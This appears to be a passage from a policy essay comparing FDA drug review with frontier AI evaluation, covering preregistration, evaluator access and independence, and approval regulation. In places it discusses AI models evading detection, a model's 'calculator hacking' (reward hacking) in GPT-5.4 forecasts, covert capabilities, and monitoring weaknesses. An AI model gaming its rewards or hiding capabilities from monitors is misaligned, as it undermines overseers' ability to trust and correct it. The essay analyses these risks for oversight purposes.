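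Under item 6(ii), which covers the overall verdict, the developer must state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues call this a falsification condition. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered in advance how it would interpret the evidence, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the invented example, the developer sent its conditions to the British and American government AI institutes before testing. The model would move to a higher risk tier if it met at least three of five conditions, such as raising novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points or beating the average expert on two or more benchmarks.

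An outsider could check a verdict against that rule, but the rule is questionable. A model that raised novices' performance by 60 points and met only one other condition would stay in the lower tier, although the uplift study is probably the closest of the five measures to the danger. The developer would still get full marks, because STREAM grades how well a developer reports its tests and reasoning, not the quality of the tests or reasoning.

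### The o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently scored most of the tests, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. The three authors had all helped write STREAM, and the companies had published their reports before it existed.

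At least one report earned half credit or more on 16 of the 23 items in the comparison. None of the reports gave concrete falsification conditions, although Anthropic and OpenAI had set thresholds for some individual tests. Reed and colleagues acknowledge that holistic judgments are harder to register than a single cutoff. They recommend that developers at least publish an indicative set of results that would signal substantially more risk than expected, which developers could revise as they learned more. This would be weaker than a binding rule-out criterion, but developers would have to change their minds publicly.

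In one of their examples, OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI couldn't have followed that recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report. But a developer free to choose between the versions after seeing both sets of scores could decide whether its new model looked more capable than its old one.

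Three reports from spring 2025 are limited evidence about current practice. *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) audited about 100,000 results from 5,816 models, though it did not use STREAM or check for falsification conditions. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. When more than one organization had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half of cases.

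### AI studies that registered their plans

Gringras's scaffolding study is a good example of registration. Before collecting data, Gringras lodged the hypotheses, scoring rules, exclusions and planned statistical analysis with the Open Science Framework, a public repository. The plan was to test whether the three scaffolds made any difference overall, compare each with direct use of the model, and then check whether the differences fell within the two-point margin.

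Two of the scaffolds stayed within the margin, but the third, which splits each question into parts and gives them to separate copies of the model, lowered safety scores by 7.3 points. One registered prediction was that scaffolds would make no difference on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, but the third scaffold lowered scores on that test by 19.3 points.

Gringras published a table of deviations from the plan, including a different main statistical model, a sixth AI model added before unblinding, and a configuration error that halved the planned output limit for scaffolded runs. A larger mistake was that the questions registered as a test of sycophancy turned out to test factual knowledge about AI. Gringras added real sycophancy questions through an addendum and kept the originals as a comparison.

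Readers can weigh these changes because they know about them. The 7.3-point drop is a raw difference in percentages, so it doesn't depend on the statistical model. The small effects of the other two scaffolds are more fragile and stop being statistically significant when Gringras leaves out Claude Opus 4.6. That model had also helped build the testing software, which is a good reason to check the results without it.

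AI companies can register predictions about their own products too. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. They gave the new model the opening parts of real conversations with an earlier model, let it write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Their first registered hypothesis was that these forecasts would be more accurate than assuming the new model would misbehave at the previous model's rates. The data did not support this hypothesis (p ≈ 0.66). The forecasts narrowly beat ones based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts (p ≈ 0.047).

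Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 across several releases, and without the registered comparison the team could have presented that figure as a straightforward success. The largest error was for a kind of cheating called calculator hacking, which the team predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies and later found in 35.2. The registration was imperfect because the team updated its method after GPT-5.4's release, although it froze the predictions before looking at the outcomes. The study also covered everyday misbehavior, where a developer can check its forecast against real use within weeks, which would be too dangerous for a forecast about biological weapons.

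A plan is also useful when researchers depart from it. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, includes a table that lists each registered analysis beside the one its researchers ran. They had planned to exclude empty answers but scored GPT-5.2's as harmful omissions. The table shows that under the registered method, the main hypothesis held for five of the six models and narrowly failed for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08). Scoring an empty answer as an omission is defensible, but readers should know that it affected the result for GPT-5.2.

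### Registering after a secret rehearsal

An AI developer could run its entire evaluation in secret, adjust the plan until the model passes, and lodge the plan the next day, which a drug company couldn't easily do with a 2,000-patient trial. Vaccaro's template therefore asks researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and to attest that data collection hasn't begun. A dishonest developer could lie about both, but it would take a bigger risk than if nobody had asked.

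*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stronger protection for studies that use AI models to classify data. Researchers register the analysis and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't have tested it on that model beforehand. Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on tasks where they knew the true answer. In one task, models had to identify AI-written peer reviews in a set from 2020, before the public had chatbots that could have written them. When a combination produced a false finding on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in about 73% of cases. The team then registered its own experiment, and six of the seven combinations that had produced a false finding on the previous model did not produce one on the next eligible model.

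A developer could borrow the idea by lodging its plan while the model is still in training. This would also help answer the objection that models change too quickly for registration. The developer would write most of the plan once, along with a precise rule for which new models it covers, and update only the details that had to change.

A developer that froze its old prompts could get a reassuringly low score from a more capable model. Prompts that mislead researchers on one model often stop working on the next, and the same may be true of prompts that bring out a model's abilities. It would be safer to fix the amount of elicitation work in advance and let engineers write new prompts on practice tasks. An outside group could keep the scored tasks secret until the prompts are finished, so that the developer couldn't rehearse on them.

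Uplift studies are harder to speed up because they need human participants. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past studies to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running new human trials as spot checks and when the prediction exceeds a preset limit. That would save months, but the prediction is likely to be least reliable for a model unlike any before it.

### Sealed plans and unexpected abilities

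Publishing a complete plan for testing whether an AI model can help build biological weapons could help someone build one. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, sorts the details into three tiers. Developers can generally publish the research question, the broad method and the study's limitations. They should share full threat models (detailed accounts of how an attack might happen) and in-depth methods only with trusted experts and agencies. Specific weaknesses and private test questions should stay with the few people who need them.

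Most of the sample plan could go in the public tier, because an attacker learns nothing useful from "at most one network in 93". For the rest, Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute, host a secure register with controlled access and review the methods before data collection begins. The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed plan. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. A developer could still seal five plans and later open the most convenient one, so the institute would also have to disclose how many plans it held.

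A sealed plan would also help with a weakness in the Forum's scheme, which lets developers decide after seeing the results whether to publish certain items, including the analysis method and key findings. This discretion makes sense if a test reveals something that attackers could exploit, but a developer could also use it to hide an embarrassing result. An institute that already had the plan could tell whether anything was missing. The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability, partly so that outsiders can check the claim.

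Another common objection is that fixed plans would discourage testers from looking for abilities nobody expected. Vaccaro replies that researchers can explore freely, provided they label the results as exploratory. Gringras, for example, noticed that the third scaffold removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing them on, and ran an unplanned follow-up experiment on question formats, labeling it as exploratory throughout. That experiment produced some of the study's most important results.

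For dangerous capabilities, that label should count for more when a result suggests the model is safe than when it shows danger. If a tester happens to find a way to make the model break into a network, the developer has seen the danger and must respond, even if the test wasn't in the plan. But failure on an improvised test is a poor reason to clear a model, because the developer may have improvised several tests and reported only one.

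### What the law requires in advance

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) offers developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to specifying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and using them to decide whether to go ahead with developing or selling a model, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. They must have a safety framework before release and, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that they must also go through the risk management process before a significant update.

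California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. The framework must cover how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). Developers must also update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state (ZwillGen, 2025). ZwillGen noted that some other states were considering similar bills.

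Of these duties, the EU's acceptance criteria and California's thresholds come closest to pre-specification, because a developer has to define them in a document that regulators can later compare with its decisions. But the duties apply to frameworks and reports, not to plans for individual tests. A developer could publish a threshold such as "significantly help" in January, test a model in June, and only then decide which score counts as significant help.

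## Reviewing all the evidence: access, independence and authority

A dated plan does little good unless someone compares it with the complete results and can act on a mismatch. At the FDA, a team of reviewers does this before a drug goes on sale. For a new drug such as the heart failure pill, the agency takes 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, then aims to decide on approval within ten months. The goal is six months for drugs that may significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition.

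### From patient records to a published decision

The sponsor submits records for every patient in a standard electronic format, so an FDA statistician can rerun the primary analysis and try others. Suppose 25 patients on the pill stopped coming to appointments, and the sponsor counted them all as having stayed out of hospital. The statistician can calculate that seven unrecorded hospital stays among them would make the result no longer statistically significant, because 167 events on the pill instead of 160 would raise the p-value from 0.02 to about 0.06. The reviewers can then look at those 25 records and judge whether seven is plausible. They could not do this from the averages in a journal article. The EMA has mostly relied on companies' own analyses, although in 2022 it began a pilot project to examine patient-level data itself.

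Inspectors visit some of the hospitals that ran the trial and compare patients' charts with the data the sponsor submitted. They choose sites that enrolled many patients or reported unusual results, but they can't visit many. In 2007 the US health department's inspector general estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites over the previous few years. The visits turn up problems that journal articles often leave out. Charles Seife, a journalism professor at New York University, identified 57 published trials in which inspectors had found serious violations, such as falsified data. He reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2015 that only 3 of the 78 resulting journal articles mentioned the violations.

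Traditionally, a physician and a statistician write separate reviews of the application, while other specialists cover manufacturing, animal studies and how the body processes the drug. The separation is useful because the physician judges whether a result is medically important and the statistician judges whether it is reliable, and those judgments can differ. In recent years the FDA has combined many of these reviews into a single document. Some researchers who use the reviews objected that this would make individual reviewers' opinions harder to find.

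The team also fills in a benefit-risk framework, a table with rows for the condition, the current treatments, the benefit, and the risks and how doctors could manage them. In each row, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions. For the heart failure pill, they would write in the benefit row that 40 fewer patients per 1,000 died or went into hospital, with nearly all of the difference coming from hospital stays. In the risk row, they would write that 18 more per 1,000 had serious kidney injury, and might add that regular blood tests could catch some cases early. The framework does not assign weights to these entries, so two careful reviewers could fill in identical tables and still disagree about approval.

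For difficult cases the FDA can consult an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts who question the company and the agency's reviewers in public and then usually hold a nonbinding vote. For example, after a panel narrowly voted to keep the heart-risk requirement for all new diabetes drugs, the FDA proposed dropping it. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval et al., 2023) found that the agency approved 97% of drugs after a vote in favor and about a third after a vote against. It also found that the FDA was holding far fewer meetings than a decade earlier. In 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug center, said he wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs.

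Under FDA regulations, the file on a decision must record significant differences of opinion among the staff and how the agency resolved them. Any employee who worked on the matter can add a memo to the file. Under a 2007 law, neither managers nor the reviewer may alter a scientific review once it is final. The same law requires the FDA, when it approves a drug with a new active ingredient, to publish the reviews within 30 days, including a summary of disagreements within the team.

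Until recently the public learned much less about rejections, because the FDA treated its rejection letters as confidential and left companies to describe them. In a 2015 study in the *BMJ*, Peter Lurie and other FDA staff compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases. The releases contained 14% of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company's release mentioned this. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 past letters, and that September it said it would publish new ones soon after sending them.

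### What keeps the judgment from becoming arbitrary

These steps make it harder for the FDA to reach a decision first and find reasons afterwards, though they don't determine how much kidney injury is acceptable to prevent a hospital stay. Access to patient-level data is probably the most important, because a reviewer who sees only the sponsor's summary can do little more than check it for internal consistency. Signed reviews that managers can't rewrite come next. Senior officials can overrule a reviewer, and sometimes do, but they have to explain their decision in a file that already contains the opposing view.

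Publication also disciplines the FDA, though more slowly. A sponsor whose drug the FDA rejects can point to a similar drug that it approved, and the agency has to be able to explain the difference, possibly to a court. The benefit-risk framework helps mainly by making omissions obvious, such as an empty row about existing treatments. Advisory committees are harder to assess because a public hearing can expose a weak argument, but the FDA decides when to hold one and what to ask.

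Access and authority didn't prevent the ADVOCATE failure, but they let the FDA demand the company's records once it learned about the missing analysis. This kind of review also depends on having enough experienced people. According to *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026), the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November, after layoffs and early retirements the year before.

### How much an outside AI evaluator gets to see

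In AI, the developer usually chooses the tests, runs most of them, interprets the results and decides whether to release the model. Outside evaluators contribute some of the evidence, on terms the developer has agreed to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) observes that the contracts are rarely public and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. It proposes four assurance levels for AI audits and places the best current practice at the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the methods for this don't exist yet.

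Access to the model varies too. Evaluators with black-box access can only send the model questions and read its answers, while those with white-box access can also examine its internal calculations and train it further. Further training can bring out abilities that prompts alone would miss. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators typically get black-box access, little technical information and days rather than weeks for testing. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Short testing periods limit how many attempts evaluators can make and how much effort they can put into drawing out the model's abilities.

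Developers have reasons to restrict access. An evaluator who can switch off a model's safeguards could misuse the model or leak the method, and one who works for several developers may carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly handle these risks with precautions that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of every file opened and rooms where visitors read documents on site.

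SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5 illustrates what an outside group can do in a week. OpenAI gave SecureBio two pre-release versions of the model from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the external filter on biological content turned off. The newer one scored 52% on SecureBio's virology test, higher than any of the human experts who had taken it. Three biologists also spent a combined 22 hours questioning the models.

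But the models themselves still refused some requests. On a set of nine protein-design tasks, the newer version refused so often that SecureBio found it difficult to draw conclusions from the rest. On one task it refused every time but still earned points, because it went on to give much of the answer. A version that almost never refuses, like the ones OpenAI uses for its own tests, would have made these results much easier to interpret. SecureBio said it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, so it was uncertain about them.

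### Who can publish, redact or delay

SecureBio belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators. The forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for an independent assessment, covering access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and the handling of sensitive information. In its published principles, SecureBio says it applies these conditions by asking for versions of the model without safeguards, disclosing inadequate access in its report, and refusing any funding that depends on the results. Developers see a draft and can flag confidential business information for redaction, but they cannot remove a result because it is unfavorable. SecureBio says whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

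SecureBio also keeps some of its test questions private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the questions it has shared. A model trained on the shared questions would probably score higher on those. This comparison serves some of the same purpose as an FDA inspection, because it checks the result against something the company could not have prepared for.

A newer arrangement places evaluators inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, office space, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access as similar to an employee's. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings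 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays.

| Reviewer | Who publishes | What the company can do |
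|---|---|---|
| FDA staff | The FDA | Ask the FDA to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information |
| SecureBio, under its own principles | SecureBio | Read a draft and identify confidential business information |
| METR staff at Anthropic | METR | Require some redactions, but not veto a report |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Each assessor | Redact confidential information and request delays |
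| METR, under its older terms with Anthropic | METR, if Anthropic allowed it | Veto the review or redact any part of it |

A company's power to redact an evaluator's report matters less if the evaluator can say whether the redactions affect its conclusions, because readers then at least know whether to be suspicious. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review. This is a broad power, since most of what an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. But METR had kept the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise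 stated that it noted every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

A veto does more damage because it can hide the whole report. If a company allows favorable reviews to be published and blocks the others, the overall picture will be wrong even if every published review is honest, as happened with the 22 antidepressant trials that never reached a journal. A right to delay can have a similar effect in AI, where a finding published three months late may concern a model that people no longer use.

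### Accepting the conclusion without the argument

METR wrote a review under the older terms in October 2026. It assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) was low for its models. The claim concerns how models behave as well as what they can do, but it raises the same problem as a capability verdict, because the developer had to combine many kinds of evidence into one conclusion.

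Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divided its argument into eight numbered claims. The first was that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another was that severe misalignment across most situations was very unlikely to have gone undetected. Others were that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. This structure helps reviewers because they can accept some claims and reject others.

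Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did roughly that in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

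Both sides would have written "low risk" on a form with a single box for the conclusion, but their reasons have different consequences. If a model is safe because of good training and monitoring, its successor may be safe for the same reasons. If it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much harm, the conclusion no longer holds once the developer trains a more capable model, as Anthropic was doing. The doubt about detection is also serious, because it leaves Anthropic's clean results as weak as those of a capability test without a positive control.

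Access made a difference even in this fairly light review, for which Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples withheld from the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change any conclusion during the company's publication check. METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May on another part of an Anthropic risk report.

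The FDA can reject a drug because the sponsor's argument doesn't support its conclusion, since the sponsor has the burden of proof. A reviewer might suspect that the heart failure pill works and still recommend rejecting it because the trial was poor. METR's finding had no such effect. It appeared in late October, about three months after the date the assessment covered, and the arrangement didn't require Anthropic to strengthen the argument before using or selling the models.

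### Who pays, and who can say no

Anthropic says that evaluators need independence and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but it is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding.

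Drug companies, like AI developers, pay for their own reviews. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review an application with clinical data, and such fees cover much of the cost of the agency's drug reviews. But Congress requires the fee, the FDA keeps it even if it rejects the application, and the company can't go to a cheaper or friendlier agency. An AI developer, by contrast, can decline to renew an evaluator's contract. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that would stop developers from shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

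In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to the industry, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows. As evidence of METR's closeness to the industry, Gyges quotes its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditors with comparable ties would have to step aside.

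FDA reviewers are not entirely separate from industry either. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad reported in the *BMJ* in 2016 that 15 of 26 reviewers of cancer and blood drugs who had left the agency went on to work or consult for drug companies. METR has criticized Anthropic in print, which is some evidence that it is not too close to the company, but nobody has yet seen what happens when a critical finding would block a major Anthropic release.

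The point about authority is harder to answer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside some banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors, because they are there by law, and their agency can order the bank to change its practices. METR can publish a warning, which may embarrass a company or alert a government, but it can't stop a release.

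### Should AI have an approval body?

The obvious way to supply that authority would be to require a government agency's approval for the most advanced models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, argued for much of this in *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of what AI regulation could learn from the FDA. It recommended that developers have to prove their models are safe enough, and that regulators be able to examine the evidence directly and stop a model at several points in its development. In drug regulation, the first such point comes before a new drug is given to people, when the sponsor must file its plans with the FDA and generally wait 30 days.

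An early checkpoint matters even more for AI, because a dangerous model can do damage before it is sold, when its developer may already be using it internally and a thief could copy it. An agency that reviewed only finished products would miss both risks.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024) they define approval regulation as a government license that depends at least partly on required experiments, and they say AI fits it poorly in several ways. The product is hard to define because customers can give an AI model new tools or train it further, and several companies may contribute to the result. A pill, by contrast, contains the same molecule wherever a patient buys it. The possible harms of AI are also so unfamiliar that nobody can put reliable probabilities on them.

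That second difficulty is closely related to the lack of settled measurements. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing and verification puts "the cart before the horse", because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra is writing about the risk that people lose control of AI, where the science is especially immature, but biology evaluations have a milder version of the problem. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science and the evaluators' independence. Without a good test, an agency with legal power could end up making arbitrary decisions even if it followed formal procedures.

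Congress began requiring adequate and well-controlled investigations of drugs in 1962, but the FDA did not spell out in regulations what counted as one until 1970. The legal requirement gave companies a reason to learn how to run better trials. However, researchers already knew how to run a randomized trial in 1962, while nobody has an equally trusted method for measuring how much an AI model would help a would-be attacker. Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests first. That seems reasonable as long as somebody is collecting the evidence in the meantime.

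Another common objection is that review would be too slow. If OpenAI had submitted GPT-5.5 for a standard FDA-style review when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, the decision would be due around April 2027, and OpenAI has already released GPT-6.2. A shorter review would help but leave less time for elicitation. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA lets the manufacturer submit a plan describing future changes to the software, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A similar plan could work for modest updates to an AI model, but it would be much less suitable for a new generation of models, whose abilities nobody can list in advance.

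Drug reviewers mostly weigh benefits and risks to the same patient, who can decide with a doctor whether the risk is worth taking. With a dangerous AI capability, the users get the benefits, but the victims of an attack may never have used the model or agreed to the risk. An agency would have to weigh the benefits to users against other people's safety. The FDA has some experience with this. In 2017 it asked the maker of Opana ER, an opioid painkiller, to stop selling it because people who misused the drug were injecting it and spreading HIV and hepatitis C. But the FDA could count those infections, whereas an AI agency would have to act on attacks that hadn't happened.

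Critics of drug regulation have long complained about delay. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without making them noticeably better, although other researchers pointed out that the decline had begun before the law. Officials have reasons to be slow, because approving a harmful drug draws publicity and delaying a useful one usually doesn't. Some bias toward caution is easier to defend when most of the danger falls on people who never chose the product, but it would still hurt those who could have used an AI model for medical research or to fix security flaws.

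The opposite worry is capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. An AI agency would be vulnerable because many of the people who understand the newest models work for developers, which can pay far more than a government. Expensive approval requirements could also protect large developers from smaller competitors.

Brundage and colleagues propose something between an approval body and the present contracts. Private auditors would examine developers, and a nonprofit body with government-approved standards would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The idea comes from American accounting, where a similar board oversees the firms that audit public companies. Several of the proposal's many contributors work for organizations that could expect business from it, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, but that doesn't invalidate the comparison.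 Such a supervisor could deal with lenient auditors without having to decide which models people may use.

It would not by itself solve the problem that ADVOCATE exposed. An auditor who suspects that a developer ran a test twice and reported only the better result can ask for the first set of scores, but lacks the FDA's legal power to demand them. If the developer says those scores don't exist, the auditor needs either a log the developer can't edit or a law that makes it risky to lie.

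## Deciding when a drug misses its primary endpoint

Even with an honest plan, complete data and the power to refuse approval, a regulator can face a hard decision when a drug fails on its main outcome but looks good on others. Craven (2023), in *Study*, reports that James Johnston and two colleagues examined 210 drugs the FDA approved from 2018 to 2021 and found that 21 (10%) had missed at least one primary endpoint in a pivotal trial.

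Most of the 21 had some success as well. They had 74 primary endpoints between them, in 56 pivotal trials, and missed 27. For 13 of the drugs, the FDA cited success in another pivotal trial. This is the least worrying reason, because a good drug sometimes fails by bad luck. If a drug works and each of two trials has an 80% chance of detecting it, at least one of them will miss 36% of the time. For 10 drugs the FDA cited good results on secondary or exploratory endpoints, and for 7 a favorable post hoc analysis, meaning one that somebody devised after seeing the data. (It gave more than one reason for some drugs.)

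Four of the drugs each had only one pivotal trial, which missed every primary endpoint. Three of these were for cancers and one was for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder. The FDA consulted an advisory committee on only 3 of the 21 drugs. It required or requested a later study of the missed endpoint, or a related one, for 7.

HCPLive notes that Johnston and colleagues couldn't examine rejected applications because the FDA's public database leaves them out. The 10% is therefore the share of approved drugs that had missed an endpoint, and doesn't measure how likely a drug is to win approval after a miss. The FDA would have approved half of the drugs that missed an endpoint if it rejected another 21 of them, but only a tenth if it rejected another 189.

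### Carvedilol's effect on deaths

In the early 1990s most doctors avoided giving beta-blockers to patients with heart failure, because these drugs can weaken the heart's pumping in the short term. SmithKline Beecham tested one of them, carvedilol, in four American trials with 1,094 patients. The primary endpoint was how well patients could exercise in two trials, quality of life in a third, which enrolled patients with severe disease, and worsening heart failure in the fourth, which enrolled patients with milder disease. Worsening heart failure meant dying of heart failure, being hospitalized for it, or having a lasting need for more medication.

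Carvedilol met its primary endpoint in only one of four trials. In 1995, however, the board monitoring patients' safety recommended stopping the program early because far fewer patients were dying on the drug. Across the four trials, 31 of 398 patients on placebo had died (7.8%), compared with 22 of 696 on carvedilol (3.2%; p < 0.001).

None of the protocols had named death from any cause as the primary endpoint. The FDA's advisory committee declined to recommend approval in May 1996, then recommended it in February 1997 after the company presented further analyses. The FDA approved carvedilol that year for slowing the progression of heart failure, a more modest claim than reducing deaths.

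The biostatisticians Lloyd Fisher and Lemuel Moyé debated the case in *Controlled Clinical Trials* in 1999. Moyé argued that researchers who choose an endpoint based on the data can't say how often their method would lead to a wrong conclusion, so the p-value for deaths couldn't be trusted, however small it was. Fisher thought it unreasonable to set aside a large effect on survival because the protocols had named other outcomes. Death matters more to patients than exercise does, and the safety board was always going to monitor deaths.

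A later trial supported Fisher on the drug itself. COPERNICUS, published in 2001, enrolled 2,289 patients with severe heart failure and had death from any cause as its primary endpoint. There were 190 deaths on placebo and 130 on carvedilol, a reduction of about 35%, compared with the 65% suggested by the earlier trials. The patients in COPERNICUS were sicker, which may explain some of the difference, but unexpected findings also tend to shrink when researchers test them again. A trial that is stopped because its results look striking is likely to overestimate the effect.

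Moyé had a better example in another heart failure drug, losartan. The ELITE trial, published in 1997, compared it with an older drug, captopril, in 722 elderly patients. The primary endpoint was kidney damage, and the drugs did about equally well. But 17 of 352 patients on losartan died, compared with 32 of 370 on captopril (p = 0.035). The researchers then ran ELITE II with 3,152 patients and made death the primary endpoint. This time losartan showed no survival advantage, with 280 deaths on losartan and 250 on captopril in groups of almost equal size.

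A rough correction for multiplicity would have separated the two findings in advance. Carvedilol's result would have stayed significant after a Bonferroni correction for fifty outcomes, while losartan's would have failed a correction for two. Nobody knows how many outcomes to correct for when a finding is unplanned, but the right number is usually more than one.

### What a miss does to the other results

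Many trials test their endpoints in a planned order, and the sponsor may make a formal claim about a secondary endpoint only if the primary endpoint has succeeded. Suppose a useless drug has one primary and ten secondary endpoints, all unrelated, and each has a 2.5% chance of favoring the drug by luck. Under the planned order, the sponsor makes a false claim at most 2.5% of the time, because any claim requires success on the primary endpoint. If the sponsor can still make claims about secondary endpoints after the primary one fails, the chance of at least one false claim rises to about 24%.

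A secondary endpoint's p-value of 0.02 comes from the same patients and arithmetic whether or not the trial met its primary endpoint. After a miss, though, the false-positive rate that the sponsor planned for the whole trial no longer applies to it. Statisticians call such a p-value nominal, and a careful reviewer treats it as a reason to investigate further.

A single p-value arguably should not outweigh all the other evidence. A p-value of 0.049 is barely stronger evidence than one of 0.051, and the American Statistical Association warned in 2016 against basing policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. That year, Stuart Pocock and Gregg Stone suggested in the *New England Journal of Medicine* twelve questions to ask when the primary outcome fails, including whether the trial was too small, whether the outcome was appropriate, and whether evidence from elsewhere favors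 the treatment.

These are sensible questions, but they can recreate the original problem. If a useless drug had an independent 10% chance of an encouraging answer to each of the twelve, it would get at least one 72% of the time, so a reviewer needs to count the discouraging answers too.

The FDA doesn't treat the p-value as decisive either. The FDA (2026) briefing document on deramiocel, a cell therapy it later rejected, lists many factors that affect the strength of a trial, including the size of the effect, whether different outcomes agree, and whether the result holds under other reasonable assumptions about missing data. Agreement between outcomes is persuasive only if they could have disagreed. Two walking tests on the same patients will usually agree, whether the cause is the drug, chance, or patients guessing that they are taking it. Two separate trials are much less likely to agree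 by chance.

### Aducanumab, Relyvrio and Elevidys

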